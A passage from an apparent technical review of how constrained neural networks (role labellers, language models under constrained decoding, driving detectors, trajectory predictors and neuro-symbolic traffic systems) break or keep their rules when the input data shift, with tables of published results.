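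The Brown test is small, however, with only 804 verbs. The plain network trained on all the data produced duplicates for 27 of them, compared with about 14 expected at the newspaper rate. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the plain network's rate very likely rose with the shift. The network trained with the soft loss produced duplicates for 10 verbs, compared with an expected 7. That difference could easily be chance, so its rate may not have risen.

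The PropBank rule was harder to teach. On the newspaper development data, the penalties lowered its violation rate only from 3.23% to 2.99%, and a heavier penalty sharply reduced F1 without reducing violations much. Li, Palmer and colleagues conclude that a rule that depends on outside knowledge has to be enforced when the network is in use. They couldn't measure violations of the rule on either test set because both lack the verb senses needed to check it.

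Using a rule in training doesn't reliably help on new text either. *Learning Semantic Role Labeling from Compatible Label Sequences* (2023) trained networks to predict PropBank roles together with those of VerbNet, another role scheme, and added a rule about which pairs of roles are compatible. With the rule, F1 hardly changed on newspaper text but fell on Brown by 0.5 points for VerbNet roles and 0.1 for PropBank roles.

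### Adjusting the network for each sentence

Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, whose final version appeared in 2019, apply the rules when the network is in use. Their method, gradient-based inference, briefly retrains the network on each sentence:

1. Make a copy of the trained weights.
2. Run the network with the copied weights and measure how far its output breaks the rules. If the violation is zero, return the output.
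3. Otherwise, change the copied weights by gradient descent to lower the score of that output. The larger the violation, the stronger the push. A second term pulls the copy back towards the original weights.
4. Return to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds, which was ten for role labelling.

The method then discards the copy and starts the next sentence from the original weights. It needs no correct labels, only a way to measure violations. The rounds can run out before the network finds an allowed output, so this is not a hard layer.

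Lee and colleagues used the rule that arguments must match phrases in the parse tree. In "it is really like this", the network first marked "really like this" as one argument of "is", although the tree contains no such phrase. After seven rounds, it had correctly separated "really", as an adverb, from "like this".

They trained one network to label roles and another to produce parse trees, both on news text from OntoNotes, a corpus of several genres. The parser had to follow a different rule, that its output commands must build a complete tree. The failure rate below is the share of sentences that break a rule before any correction. "Fixed" is the share of those failures that the method made fully compliant, and F1 covers only the sentences that initially failed.

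| Genre | Roles: failure rate (%) | Roles: fixed (%) | Roles: F1 before → after | Parser: failure rate (%) | Parser: fixed (%) | Parser: F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News text (in-distribution) | 18.1 | – | – | 11.9 | – | – |
| Broadcast conversation | 26.9 | 53.9 | 39.7 → 52.4 | 19.3 | 98.8 | 56.4 → 59.0 |
| Broadcast news | 18.5 | 55.2 | 39.3 → 50.6 | 11.7 | 98.1 | 63.2 → 68.8 |
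| Bible | 10.0 | 62.3 | 47.2 → 63.7 | 9.8 | 97.8 | 71.4 → 75.8 |
| Telephone conversation | 19.1 | 54.6 | 47.7 → 58.0 | 10.1 | 86.2 | 56.9 → 57.6 |
| Weblogs | 20.3 | 44.1 | 47.6 → 57.4 | 17.6 | 95.3 | 62.0 → 63.2 |

A change of genre did not always bring more violations. Lee and colleagues write that every genre except the Bible had a higher failure rate than news text, which is true for role labelling but not for their parser. The parser also failed slightly less often on broadcast news and telephone conversation than on news text. A complete tree can still be wrong, and the parser was less accurate on broadcast news, with an F1 between 68 and 81 depending on the programme, compared with 85 on its own news test.

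A genre's difficulty matters as well as its unfamiliarity. When He and colleagues trained a network on all of these genres, it scored 93.6 on the Bible and between 80 and 85 on the others. The low failure rates on biblical text therefore probably reflect easy sentences.

The repairs raised F1 in every genre, but in role labelling they left many violations. About 12% of all sentences in broadcast conversation and about 11% in weblogs still broke the rule afterwards. On a network trained on all genres, raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds fixed another 11% of the failures, but it increased the running time for 25,600 examples from 288 to 556 minutes, compared with 109 minutes for the plain network.

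The F1 gains for role labelling also depend on parse trees that human annotators drew. Those trees give the network the true phrase boundaries, which it would not have on new text. A real system would have to get its trees from a parser, whose accuracy falls when the genre changes.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, without such help, a network learned to translate strings of letters under the rule that the output must contain three times as many a's as the input. It made no mistakes on its training strings, which had 2 to 20 letters. On strings of 21 to 24 letters, it still used only legal letter patterns but often got the number of a's wrong. Gradient-based inference fixed 65% of these failures in up to 100 rounds and raised accuracy on them from 75.2% to 82.4%.

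### Exact search

He and colleagues enforced rules with A* search, a standard method for finding the best path without trying every one. The search builds tag sequences from left to right and keeps the partial sequences in a queue. It ranks each by its score so far plus the best score that the remaining words could add if no rules applied. That estimate is never too low, so the first complete sequence to reach the front of the queue is the best one the rules allow. The search can take exponentially long in the worst case, but it is usually fast because the network scores one tag well above the others for most words.

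On the newspaper development data, enforcing unique core roles cut duplicates from 37 to 5 and raised F1 only from 82.7 to 82.8. He et al. describe the violations as eliminated, although they report five remaining. The human labels contain 24 duplicates, so even without enforcement the network broke the rule almost as rarely as the annotators did. A 2005 system had no violations of this rule or of two related ones, but its F1 was only 77.4.

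Repair could also replace a correct label with a wrong one. In "Housing starts are expected to quicken a bit from August's pace", the network labelled both "a bit" and "from August's pace" as ARG2 of "quicken". The label was correct for "a bit", but "from August's pace" should have been ARG3. Because the sequence ARG0, ARG1, ARG2 is more common in the training data, the search removed the duplicate by changing "a bit" to ARG1, which satisfied the rule but left both phrases mislabelled.

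Enforcing one rule can increase violations of another. When He and colleagues penalised arguments that did not match the parse tree, F1 rose to 83.2 with an automatic parser and to 85.0 with human-drawn trees. But duplicate roles rose from 37 to more than 100, probably because the search split long arguments into smaller phrases and gave each the same role.

The parse-tree rule also helped less on text other than news. With an automatic parser, it added 0.4 points of F1 on the news portion of OntoNotes and between 0 and 0.2 on the other six genres. He and colleagues expected this, since parsers are unreliable on unfamiliar text. The shift affects the rule as well as the network, because the rule allows arguments based on the output of the parser, which is another network.

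### When the rule contradicts the right answer

In their main tests, Lee and colleagues applied the parse-tree rule only to the 81% of examples where the tree was consistent with the correct roles. They then added trees that contradicted the correct roles and compared their method with A* search.

| Method | Trees | F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 84.40 | 69.4 |
| A* search | Consistent | 84.51 | 70.5 |
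| Gradient-based inference | Consistent | 85.63 | 71.0 |
| A* search | Some contradictory | 77.48 | 58.3 |
| Gradient-based inference | Some contradictory | 84.87 | 68.5 |

With contradictory trees, A* search lost almost seven points of F1 and eleven of exact match. Gradient-based inference lost about one point of exact match but still gained half a point of F1, because it tended to drop a doubtful argument instead of forcing it to fit the tree. The stricter method also lost more when Bortolotti and colleagues enforced wrong formulas.

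However, A* search did not fully enforce the rule in this comparison. With consistent trees, it fixed only 40% of the failures, compared with 42% for gradient-based inference. A full search with a strict rule would fix every sentence that has an allowed output, so this version must have used a limited penalty or stopped early. A strict search might have done even worse with the contradictory trees.

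He et al. avoided the problem by leaving some rules out. One of these rules allows a word like "who" to be labelled only if the phrase it refers to also has a role. The human labels violate this rule 61 times in the development data, and enforcing it lowered accuracy.

### Larger language models

These networks date from 2017 to 2020. Much larger models still break the same kinds of rules, but newer studies have mostly measured how often this happens on a single source of text. Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026), in *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, compared two fine-tuned labellers on OntoNotes. Where the two disagreed, about 3.8% of the phrases from each violated the rule against repeated roles. Gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that they prompted without training examples, also split single arguments into duplicates, and its F1 was only 42 to 44.

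In *Promptly Predicting Structures*, Mehta, Pyatkin and Srikumar (2024) turned each role into a question, such as "What would assure something?", and required that answers about the same verb not overlap. Without enforcement, between 34% and 87% of answer pairs from two 3-billion-parameter models overlapped. GPT-4 broke the rules for 5.6% of pairs on one dataset and 7.2% on another, even though its instructions included them. Enforcing the constraint with an exact search eliminated overlaps in the smaller models' answers. For one of these models, the search raised the share of verbs with every answer correct from 36.2% to 38.8% but lowered the share of correct individual answers from 63.8% to 62.1%.

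They also asked models which expressions in a document refer to the same thing. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Flan-T5-XL broke this rule in 81% of such cases on news articles and 83% on biomedical abstracts. The specialised text therefore made little difference to how often the model broke the rule, though this isn't a shift in the usual sense because the model wasn't trained on either dataset. Enforcing the rule exactly raised F1 by 4.5 points on the news articles and 8.8 on the abstracts.

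More complex inputs can cause violations that ordinary ones don't. *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025) tested models on turning sentences into graphs of their meaning. Llama 3.2's graphs were all well-formed up to a depth of eight levels, but many were malformed at nine and ten.

Language models now commonly apply hard constraints through constrained decoding, which blocks any next token (a word or part of a word) that would break a rule. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cannot make the right answer less likely if the rule allows it, because blocking some tokens rescales the probabilities of the rest, much as a semantic probabilistic layer does for whole outputs. The proof covers any input, familiar or not, but assumes that the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same.

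Constrained decoding can also raise the probability of wrong answers that obey the rule. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) finds that the distortion depends on how much probability the model initially gave to allowed tokens. If a model gives them less on unfamiliar text, constrained decoding will distort its answers more there. However, the experiments covered reasoning problems, not changes of genre.

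The rule can also stop fitting the text. Šakota and West (2025), in *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting*, study systems that extract facts using only the names in a fixed database. One text mentioned Carol Dollard, a PepsiCo employee who was not in the database. The constrained model could not write her name, so it reported that Carol Douglas worked at PepsiCo.

Šakota and West tested this by deleting some names from the database. On texts whose names were all still in the database, constraints raised an existing model's F1 from 39.8 to 42.6. On texts with deleted names, F1 was about 20 with constraints and 21 without, a difference too small to show which was better. They then trained a second model to compare the constrained and unconstrained answers and write a final one. A name that appears in only one of the two answers suggests a mistake. With constraints on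 the final answer as well, the second model's F1 was 42.0 on the texts with deleted names and 55.3 on the others.

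## Driving models moved to other countries and altered roads

Moving a role labeller from newspapers to fiction changes its inputs but leaves the rules almost intact. A similar test for the ROAD-R detectors would be driving in another country. *ROAD-Waymo* provides data for this by applying the ROAD label scheme to American video. It reports how much accuracy a detector loses in the move, but not how often the detector breaks the rules. Violations under shift are better documented in the related task of predicting where a vehicle will go next. The constraint in that task is that the predicted path stays on the road.

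### The American data and their rules

ROAD-Waymo covers 5.5 hours of video from Phoenix, San Francisco and other American cities. It has about 4 million bounding boxes on 198,000 frames, or 21 per frame, compared with fewer than five in the Oxford footage. Most of the boxes come from the existing Waymo Open Dataset, and annotators added the agent, action and location labels.

The ROAD-Waymo team adapted ROAD-R's 243 rules into a set of 251. They used a logic solver to check every label set against the rules, and the annotators revised whatever it flagged. After four rounds, no violations remained. The team corrected 6,276 tubes (series of boxes that each follow one road user), nearly 12% of the total, so trained people also break these rules fairly often when they label video.

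This checking let the team use the rule that nothing moves towards the car and away from it at once, which ROAD-R had to leave out. But the checking also enforces false rules. In both countries, some signals show a green arrow beside a red light. If an annotator labelled such a signal both red and green, the solver would flag it and the annotator would have to delete a correct label.

### Which British rules fail in America

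Some obvious differences between British and American traffic need not break ROAD's constraints. ROAD labels lanes by whether their traffic is oncoming, not by their side of the road, so driving on the right need not break any rule. Turning right at a red light, which is legal in most of the United States, doesn't break one either, because each constraint covers the labels on a single box, and the car and the light have separate boxes. The rule that a light is never red and amber together is false in Britain but true of ordinary American lights, which go straight from red to green.

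Some British rules fail because the list of labels changed. ROAD-Waymo dropped "overtake" and added "move left" and "move right". The ROAD-R rules it removed include several that require a car, bus or large vehicle to have at least one action from a fixed list, which includes overtaking but neither of the new labels. If a developer kept the rule for cars in a hard layer, an American car whose only action was "move left" would break it, and the layer would have to add a wrong action, such as "brake", or remove the label "car". At most 0.6% of American car boxes have one of the new labels, so this error would be rare.

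### Detection across the Atlantic

The ROAD-Waymo team trained the same I3D detector on each country's video and on both together. These are its f-mAP scores.

| Test video | Labels | Trained on the same country | Trained on the other country | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Agents | 24.1 | 11.8 | 26.0 |
| | Actions | 15.9 | 3.9 | 15.8 |
| | Locations | 10.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| American | Agents | 15.4 | 5.3 | 16.6 |
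| | Actions | 13.0 | 3.5 | 13.4 |
| | Locations | 12.9 | 2.5 | 12.6 |

The paper reports that scores fall more than threefold when an Oxford detector moves to America, but not in the other direction. This difference holds only for agents. The American detector's score for actions falls from 13.0 at home to 3.9 in Oxford, and its score for locations falls from 12.9 to 4.0. These drops could lead to more constraint violations, since many of the constraints specify which actions an agent may take, and a detector that still finds cars but misidentifies their actions can violate them in many ways.

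The team also tried a standard adaptation method, which adds unlabelled American video to the training data and pushes the network towards features that are similar in both countries. It did little better than the plain Oxford detector.

The paper tests soft losses only on American video and does not test transfer. The Gödel loss raised the test score for locations from 15.7 to 16.9 and for agents from 19.6 to 20.0, but lowered the score for actions from 16.0 to 15.7. The Łukasiewicz loss, which did best in Oxford, changed each score by less than 0.3. Training with the rules took about 2.75 times as long as training without them. The paper suggests that the losses also reduce the risk of rule-breaking predictions, but it gives no violation counts, and in Oxford the same kind of loss had no significant effect on violations.

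Nobody appears to have counted violations when a detector moves between these two countries, whether the detector is plain, trained with a soft loss or followed by a hard layer. This count would be the most direct test still missing of how well constrained networks keep their rules under shift, and it needs no new footage. One could train a plain detector and a penalised one on the Oxford video, run both on the American video, and count the boxes that break a rule found in both lists. Repairing the same outputs with a hard layer and scoring them again would show how much the layer lowers accuracy.

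### Bending the road

A trajectory predictor takes a vehicle's recent movement and a detailed map, and returns one or more paths the vehicle might follow. Because the map is part of the input, a program can check whether a path stays on the road.

In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) altered the maps in Argoverse, a dataset from Pittsburgh and Miami. They rotated each scene so that the vehicle faces along the x axis, then shifted map points sideways, from (x, y) to (x, y + f(x − b)). The function f is zero for negative values and b is 5 metres, so the road behind the vehicle and just in front of it does not change.

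They used three shapes for f: a single turn, two opposite turns, and a ripple. In one of their single turns, f(x) = 0.002x³ for the first 10 metres, and then the road continues straight. At that point, the road has moved 2 metres sideways and points about 31 degrees away from its original direction. Another 20 metres on, it is 14 metres from its original position.

A vehicle can take a sharp bend only up to a certain speed, so the researchers slowed its recorded movement where it exceeded that speed. This maximum is √(0.7gR), where g is gravitational acceleration, R is the radius of the tightest bend and 0.7 is the assumed coefficient of friction. For a radius of 20 metres, it is about 42 km/h.

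For each scene and predictor, they tried 60 alterations and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The violation rate here is the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point is off the road.

| Predictor | Original roads | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
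| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three are neural networks. On the original roads they almost never broke the rule, and most of their few violations came from errors in the map. The lane follower shows that a vehicle could drive the altered roads safely.

These are worst cases, so they overstate how often a predictor would fail on an ordinary drive. But Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads with similar bends, and found real places where LaneGCN's prediction left the road.

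They suspect that the networks mostly extrapolate the vehicle's past movement, which works in training because a vehicle's recent path usually indicates where it is heading. Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on Track*, tried removing past movement from the input, but this didn't help. On single turns, the total probability that LaneGCN gave to off-road paths rose from 38% to 55%. The original network may still be extrapolating, but removing past movement doesn't make a network learn to follow the map.

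Retraining on altered roads helped somewhat. Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN for ten more passes on a mixture of original and altered scenes, which lowered its worst-case violation rate from 66% to 46% without changing its accuracy on the original roads. On the gentlest bends, the rate fell only from 8% to 7%. The 46% rate is high given that the retraining included the same three kinds of bend as the test.

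### A penalty for leaving the road

Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, tested a soft off-road loss on original and altered roads. Their networks predict six paths for each vehicle, and ordinary training corrects only the path closest to the one the vehicle took. The off-road loss applies to all six. For each predicted point, it adds the point's distance outside the road plus a safety margin. Points inside the road by at least the margin add nothing.

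Their off-road score is also a distance penalty, so it reflects how far paths stray as well as how often. On original roads, the average error is the mean distance in metres between the true path and the closest of the six predictions. Each cell lists the plain network's result first and the penalised network's second.

| Network | Dataset | Off-road score, original roads | Off-road score, altered roads | Average error (m) |
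|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBots | nuScenes | 1.93 → 1.09 | 4.69 → 3.34 | 1.27 → 1.26 |
| AutoBots | Argoverse 2 | 0.30 → 0.21 | 1.19 → 1.01 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Wayformer | nuScenes | 2.73 → 1.58 | 8.89 → 7.41 | 1.08 → 1.07 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 0.68 → 0.28 | 4.16 → 1.69 | 0.87 → 0.87 |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy and helped on every kind of road, but in three of the four cases it helped less on altered roads. For Wayformer on nuScenes, the reduction shrank from 42% to 17%. The penalty also did not make up for the shift, since in all four cases the penalised network strayed further on altered roads than the plain network did on the original ones.

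Adding two more penalties, for driving against traffic and for predicting paths that are too similar, could undo much of the off-road loss's benefit. On altered Argoverse 2 roads, Wayformer scored 3.53 with all three, compared with 1.69 with the off-road loss alone. Rahimi and Alahi trained the combined version by adjusting an already trained network, which they say may limit the improvement.

### Building the road into the output

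Hallgarten and colleagues use a wrapper that converts each scene to coordinates relative to the centre of a lane before passing it to the network. Each position becomes a distance along the lane and a distance to one side, so a bent road looks nearly straight. The network predicts a path in these coordinates, and the wrapper converts it back. This reduces the shift itself by making unfamiliar input resemble the training data. It doesn't forbid off-road paths, since the network can still predict a point far to one side.

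*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a hard layer. Its program extracts the left and right edges of the road from the map for every direction the vehicle may take. For each pair of opposite edge points, the network outputs two positive weights that sum to 1, and the path runs through the weighted average of the two points, which always lies between them. If the edges are 7 metres apart and the left one has weight 0.3, the path is 4.9 metres from the left edge. A final step drives a simulated vehicle along this path within fixed limits on acceleration and turning.

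The next table gives off-road percentages for the plain and the modified network. Hallgarten and colleagues measured the probability each network assigned to off-road paths, and the table shows their results for double turns. Abouelazm and colleagues measured the share of paths that left the road, using altered scenes that covered all three kinds of bend.

| Network | Change | Off-road, original roads (%) | Off-road, altered roads (%) | Average error, original roads (m) |
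|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | Lane coordinates | 0.7 → 1.1 | 63.9 → 3.5 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| MultiPath++ | Lane coordinates | 1.7 → 1.2 | 67.1 → 3.7 | 0.77 → 0.84 |
| HPTR | Path between road edges | 1.5 → 0.2 | 66 → 1 | 0.88 → 0.95 |

Both changes removed nearly all violations on altered roads but increased error on familiar roads by 8% to 14%. Neither team tested an off-road penalty on the same network, so the advantage over a soft loss is probably large, but its size is uncertain. The lane coordinates also improved accuracy on altered roads. LaneGCN's error on double turns fell from 2.37 to 0.99 metres, measured against the true path bent in the same way as the road.

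The remaining 1% for HPTR comes from smoothing the road edges, which moves them slightly, so the layer doesn't enforce exactly the real rule. The layer also depends on the map. The program failed to extract edges in 0.28% of scenes because of gaps in the map data, and if a road has changed since it was mapped, the layer will keep the path on the old road.

The limits on acceleration and turning cause part of the loss in accuracy. Of the recorded paths in Argoverse 2, 29% break those limits somewhere, largely because of noise in the recordings. Even a perfect predictor that stayed within the limits would therefore have an average error of 0.21 metres if it gave one path per vehicle. On left U-turns, which were absent from the training data, the layer reduced the average error from 7.42 to 3.11 metres, but every prediction still ended more than 2 metres from the right place.

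### From intersections to motorways

Tests on bent maps keep the same cities and the same kind of traffic. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a larger shift on a planner, which chooses a vehicle's path instead of predicting the paths of other vehicles. The planner learns what counts as normal driving from recordings of human drivers, then searches for a path that satisfies this learned rule and fixed limits on speed and distance to other vehicles. They trained it on one recording of an urban intersection and ran it elsewhere without retraining. The rates below are percentages of time steps.

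| Test data | Speed limit broken | Distance rule broken | Learned rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another intersection recording | 5.84 | 3.31 | 0.08 |
| Roundabouts | 3.34 | 4.70 | 0.00 |
| Motorways | 3.62 | 4.58 | 0.00 |

The planner's overall success score stayed at about 85% throughout. It kept its learned rule perfectly, which is the result Geng and colleagues emphasise (last column), but it broke the distance rule more often, so the learned rule misses something important. The solver should be able to enforce the speed limit exactly, so a correct hard layer would have left no speed violations. Geng and colleagues ran only their own planner on the roundabouts and motorways, so there is no plain or penalised version to compare it with.

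The listed speed limit is also 13.9 metres per second, or 50 km/h. That suits an urban intersection, but a planner that obeyed it on a motorway would be dangerously slow.

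## Simulated traffic scenes with unseen combinations and changed rules (SDD-OIA)

Unlike the rule about staying on a mapped road, rules about red lights and pedestrians depend on what a network recognises in a picture. A hard layer guarantees only that the action obeys the rules given the detections, as in the earlier example of the missed pedestrian. Two studies of simulated traffic scenes, one with changed rules and one with unfamiliar pictures, give some idea of how often the action can still be wrong. Both measured how often the actions were right, not how often they broke the rules.

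### From a picture to an action

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks for systems that combine neural networks with rules. One task uses BDD-OIA, an existing set of about 23,000 dashcam pictures of complicated traffic scenes. Annotators marked each picture with the actions that are safe (forward, stop, left or right) and with 21 yes-or-no facts about the scene, called concepts. Nine concepts concern the road ahead, such as "green light" or "person", while six concern the left side and six the right, such as whether there is a lane to turn into.

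The rules map concepts to actions. A green light, traffic to follow or a clear road means the car may go forward. A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means it must stop, and a car that must stop may not go forward. Taken literally, these rules contradict one another when a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, so a system that enforces them exactly has to give stopping priority or treat that combination as impossible.

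Labels on real images don't fit the rules perfectly either. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) checked a stop rule over six simplified concepts against BDD-OIA's stop labels and found 97.1% agreement. A layer that enforced this rule exactly would get about 3% of the stop labels wrong even if it recognised every concept correctly.

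BDD-OIA also gives researchers no control over which combinations appear in training. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built a synthetic counterpart, SDD-OIA, with the same concepts, actions and default rules. Its generator picks the safe actions, then concepts that lead to them, then objects that show those concepts. It places the objects at a crossroads and renders the scene in 3D. In one scene, the light is green, the road is clear, and there is an open lane on the right but none on the left, so the safe actions are forward and right. Every concept is visible in the picture, and the concepts always determine the actions. The dataset has 9,748 pictures for training, validation and ordinary testing, and 1,000 for out-of-distribution tests.

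### Two ways to apply the rules

DeepProbLog combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The network assigns a probability to each concept, and DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to a given action. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.6 and "red light" 0.3, and either one requires a stop, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. Training adjusts the concept probabilities by comparing this result with the correct action, so the network can learn without concept labels.

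DeepProbLog is a hard layer because it assigns a probability of exactly zero to any output that the rules forbid for every combination of concepts, such as "stop and go forward". *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, and describes it as the only one of the three that guarantees compliance.

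The guarantee applies to the probabilities, so the detected concepts may not appear to justify the action. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have a probability of 0.4, the probability of stopping is 0.64, although neither concept passes a threshold of 0.5. The model can't detect a pedestrian and fail to stop, because stopping is always at least as probable as each of its causes.

Logic Tensor Networks apply the rules with fuzzy logic, using t-norms. The training loss is 1 minus a combined truth value for all the rules. With the product t-norm, which worked best on SDD-OIA, "pedestrian or red light" in the example again has the value 0.72. But fuzzy logic treats each mention of a concept as separate. With "red light" at 0.7, "red light and not red light" gets 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, though its true probability is zero. An impossible outcome can therefore count as partly true, and the loss discourages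 violations but doesn't rule them out.

In Bortolotti and colleagues' tests, Logic Tensor Networks also use fuzzy logic at inference to compute actions from concepts, so they are not purely a soft-loss method. In both systems, the rules can be replaced without retraining the network.

### An ambulance at a red light

Bortolotti and colleagues trained the systems on SDD-OIA with ordinary rules and then tested them with rules for an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light. The rules for turning changed in a similar way, while the concepts stayed the same.

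They also tested three systems without built-in rules. The first was a plain network that goes directly from picture to actions. The second put a small trained network on top of CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with captions. The third, a concept bottleneck model, predicts concepts and turns them into actions with a learned weighted sum. Only the bottleneck model received concept labels, for about 700 pictures.

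The table gives average F1 scores over ten training runs, with standard deviations after "±". The concept scores come from ordinary test pictures.

| System | Built-in rules | Concept F1 | Action F1, ordinary rules | Action F1, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Exact | 0.49 | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.09 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Fuzzy | 0.46 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| Concept bottleneck | None | 0.61 | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
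| Plain network | None | 0.44 | 0.93 ± 0.18 | 0.47 ± 0.19 |
| CLIP | None | 0.43 | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

Every system got worse, including the one with exact rules. DeepProbLog lost 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks lost 10. Neither had to learn the new rules, so both should have scored close to 1 under both sets of rules if they had recognised every concept with certainty. Their losses therefore come from wrong or uncertain concept recognition.

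Logic Tensor Networks held up better than DeepProbLog under the emergency rules despite a slightly lower concept score, so the concept scores don't explain the difference. Chance in training probably doesn't either, since the difference is about three times its standard error. The results may depend more on which concepts a network confuses than on how many.

We can learn less about changed rules from the other three results. The plain network and CLIP have no rules to replace. If both had kept giving their trained answers to familiar kinds of picture, their scores should have fallen by similar amounts, because both had matched the ordinary labels closely. Instead, the plain network's score fell by 46 points and CLIP's by 9. The test pictures probably also differed from the training pictures, and CLIP's earlier training would have helped with that. CLIP's 0.81, the best score in the test,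 is therefore weak evidence that a network without rules can handle new ones.

The plain network's scores also vary a lot between runs. Nine runs near 0.99 and one near 0.4 would produce its mean of 0.93 and standard deviation of 0.18.

The concept bottleneck model was the best at predicting concepts but the worst at predicting actions. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its poor action predictions to its weighted sum of concepts, which is too simple to represent the traffic rules.

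### Right actions from wrong concepts

Training a network only on action labels doesn't teach it to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because both mean "stop". The network might, for example, report a red light whenever either one is present. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, because the network gets the action right with concepts that don't mean what people intended.

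| Real scene | Concept reported | Ordinary rules | Emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (right) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |
| Red light and pedestrian | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |

In all six cases, the action follows exactly from the concept the network predicts, so checking the rules against those concepts would find no violations. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), the emergency exception lets the car proceed only if there are no pedestrians on the street. Writing the rule more carefully doesn't help, because this network never predicts a pedestrian.

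Action labels allow many such mistakes. The two concepts give four kinds of scene: neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, and both. The last three require a stop. A network can report any of the three stopping combinations for each of those scenes and still get every action right. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of describing the scenes, only one of which is correct.

On SDD-OIA, DeepProbLog used only about 14% of the concept combinations that appeared in either the annotations or its own outputs, so it gave many different scenes the same description.

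The network's confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether its concepts are correct. On the real images of BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog had an F1 of 72% for actions but only 34% for concepts. Its confidence in its concepts differed from their accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

Their most direct comparison of soft and hard methods under shift used handwritten digits instead of traffic. The systems had to add two digits between 0 and 4 but were trained on only certain pairs, with the sums as labels. A network trained only on 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, for example, could read 2 as 1, 3 as 4 and 4 as 5. It would get both sums right but compute 3 + 4 as 9.

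DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all got at least 90% of the familiar sums right. On sums absent from training, all three scored barely above zero, although they still recognised about 40% of the digits. The exact rule gave DeepProbLog no advantage, because it correctly added digits it had misidentified.

The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts, but this is laborious. Marconato and colleagues instead train several networks to predict the same actions but different concepts wherever the labels allow it. Where the predicted concepts differ, their average is uncertain, so a user knows to distrust that concept. On BDD-OIA, this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 84 to 58 points, and from 75 to 14 for the concepts behind "forward" and "stop". The method shows where a few concept labels would help most, but doesn't correct the concepts itself.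 *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to prevent the confusion with networks that recognise a concept by its resemblance to stored examples, and reports fewer shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

### The same rules with more objects

The emergency test changes the rules, whereas Chen kept the rules fixed and changed the pictures in a study of vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. The study included three simple tasks: adding two handwritten numbers, deciding whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

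Chen tuned models on pictures with three digits per number, three binary digits or three objects, then tested them on pictures with five and seven digits or objects. The prompt always stated the rule. The tuned end-to-end model learned to give the final answer directly.

The alternative, which Chen calls VLC, separates the two steps. The model only reads the numbers in the image, such as "640, 280". A program then converts them to binary and feeds them into a circuit that adds them exactly, giving 920. The circuit is built from the written rule, without learning. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers with InternVL3.5-8B, the second of the study's two models. In these runs, VLC used the model without tuning.

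| Task | Method | 3 digits or objects | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Tuned end to end | 92.67 | 37.93 | 13.47 |
| | Exact rule (VLC) | 85.90 | 82.60 | 78.70 |
| Odd number of ones | Tuned end to end | 99.90 | 47.87 | 53.57 |
| | Exact rule (VLC) | 95.87 | 95.37 | 87.43 |
| Shape and colour | Tuned end to end | 99.97 | 95.30 | 97.67 |
| | Exact rule (VLC) | 99.27 | 97.77 | 97.97 |

On the first two tasks, the tuned model evidently learned something that works only for three digits. With more binary digits, it did no better than guessing, while the exact rule lost only seven or eight points. But end-to-end tuning doesn't always fail, since on the shape-and-colour task the tuned model generalised almost as well as the exact rule. The study's other model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, failed to generalise on this task after the same tuning, and its score fell from 99.97% to 57.76%.

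VLC lost seven points of accuracy on three-digit addition because an untuned model read the digits, not because it used the exact rule. When Chen tuned Qwen to read the digits, VLC reached 86.46%, compared with 79.65% for end-to-end tuning of the same model.

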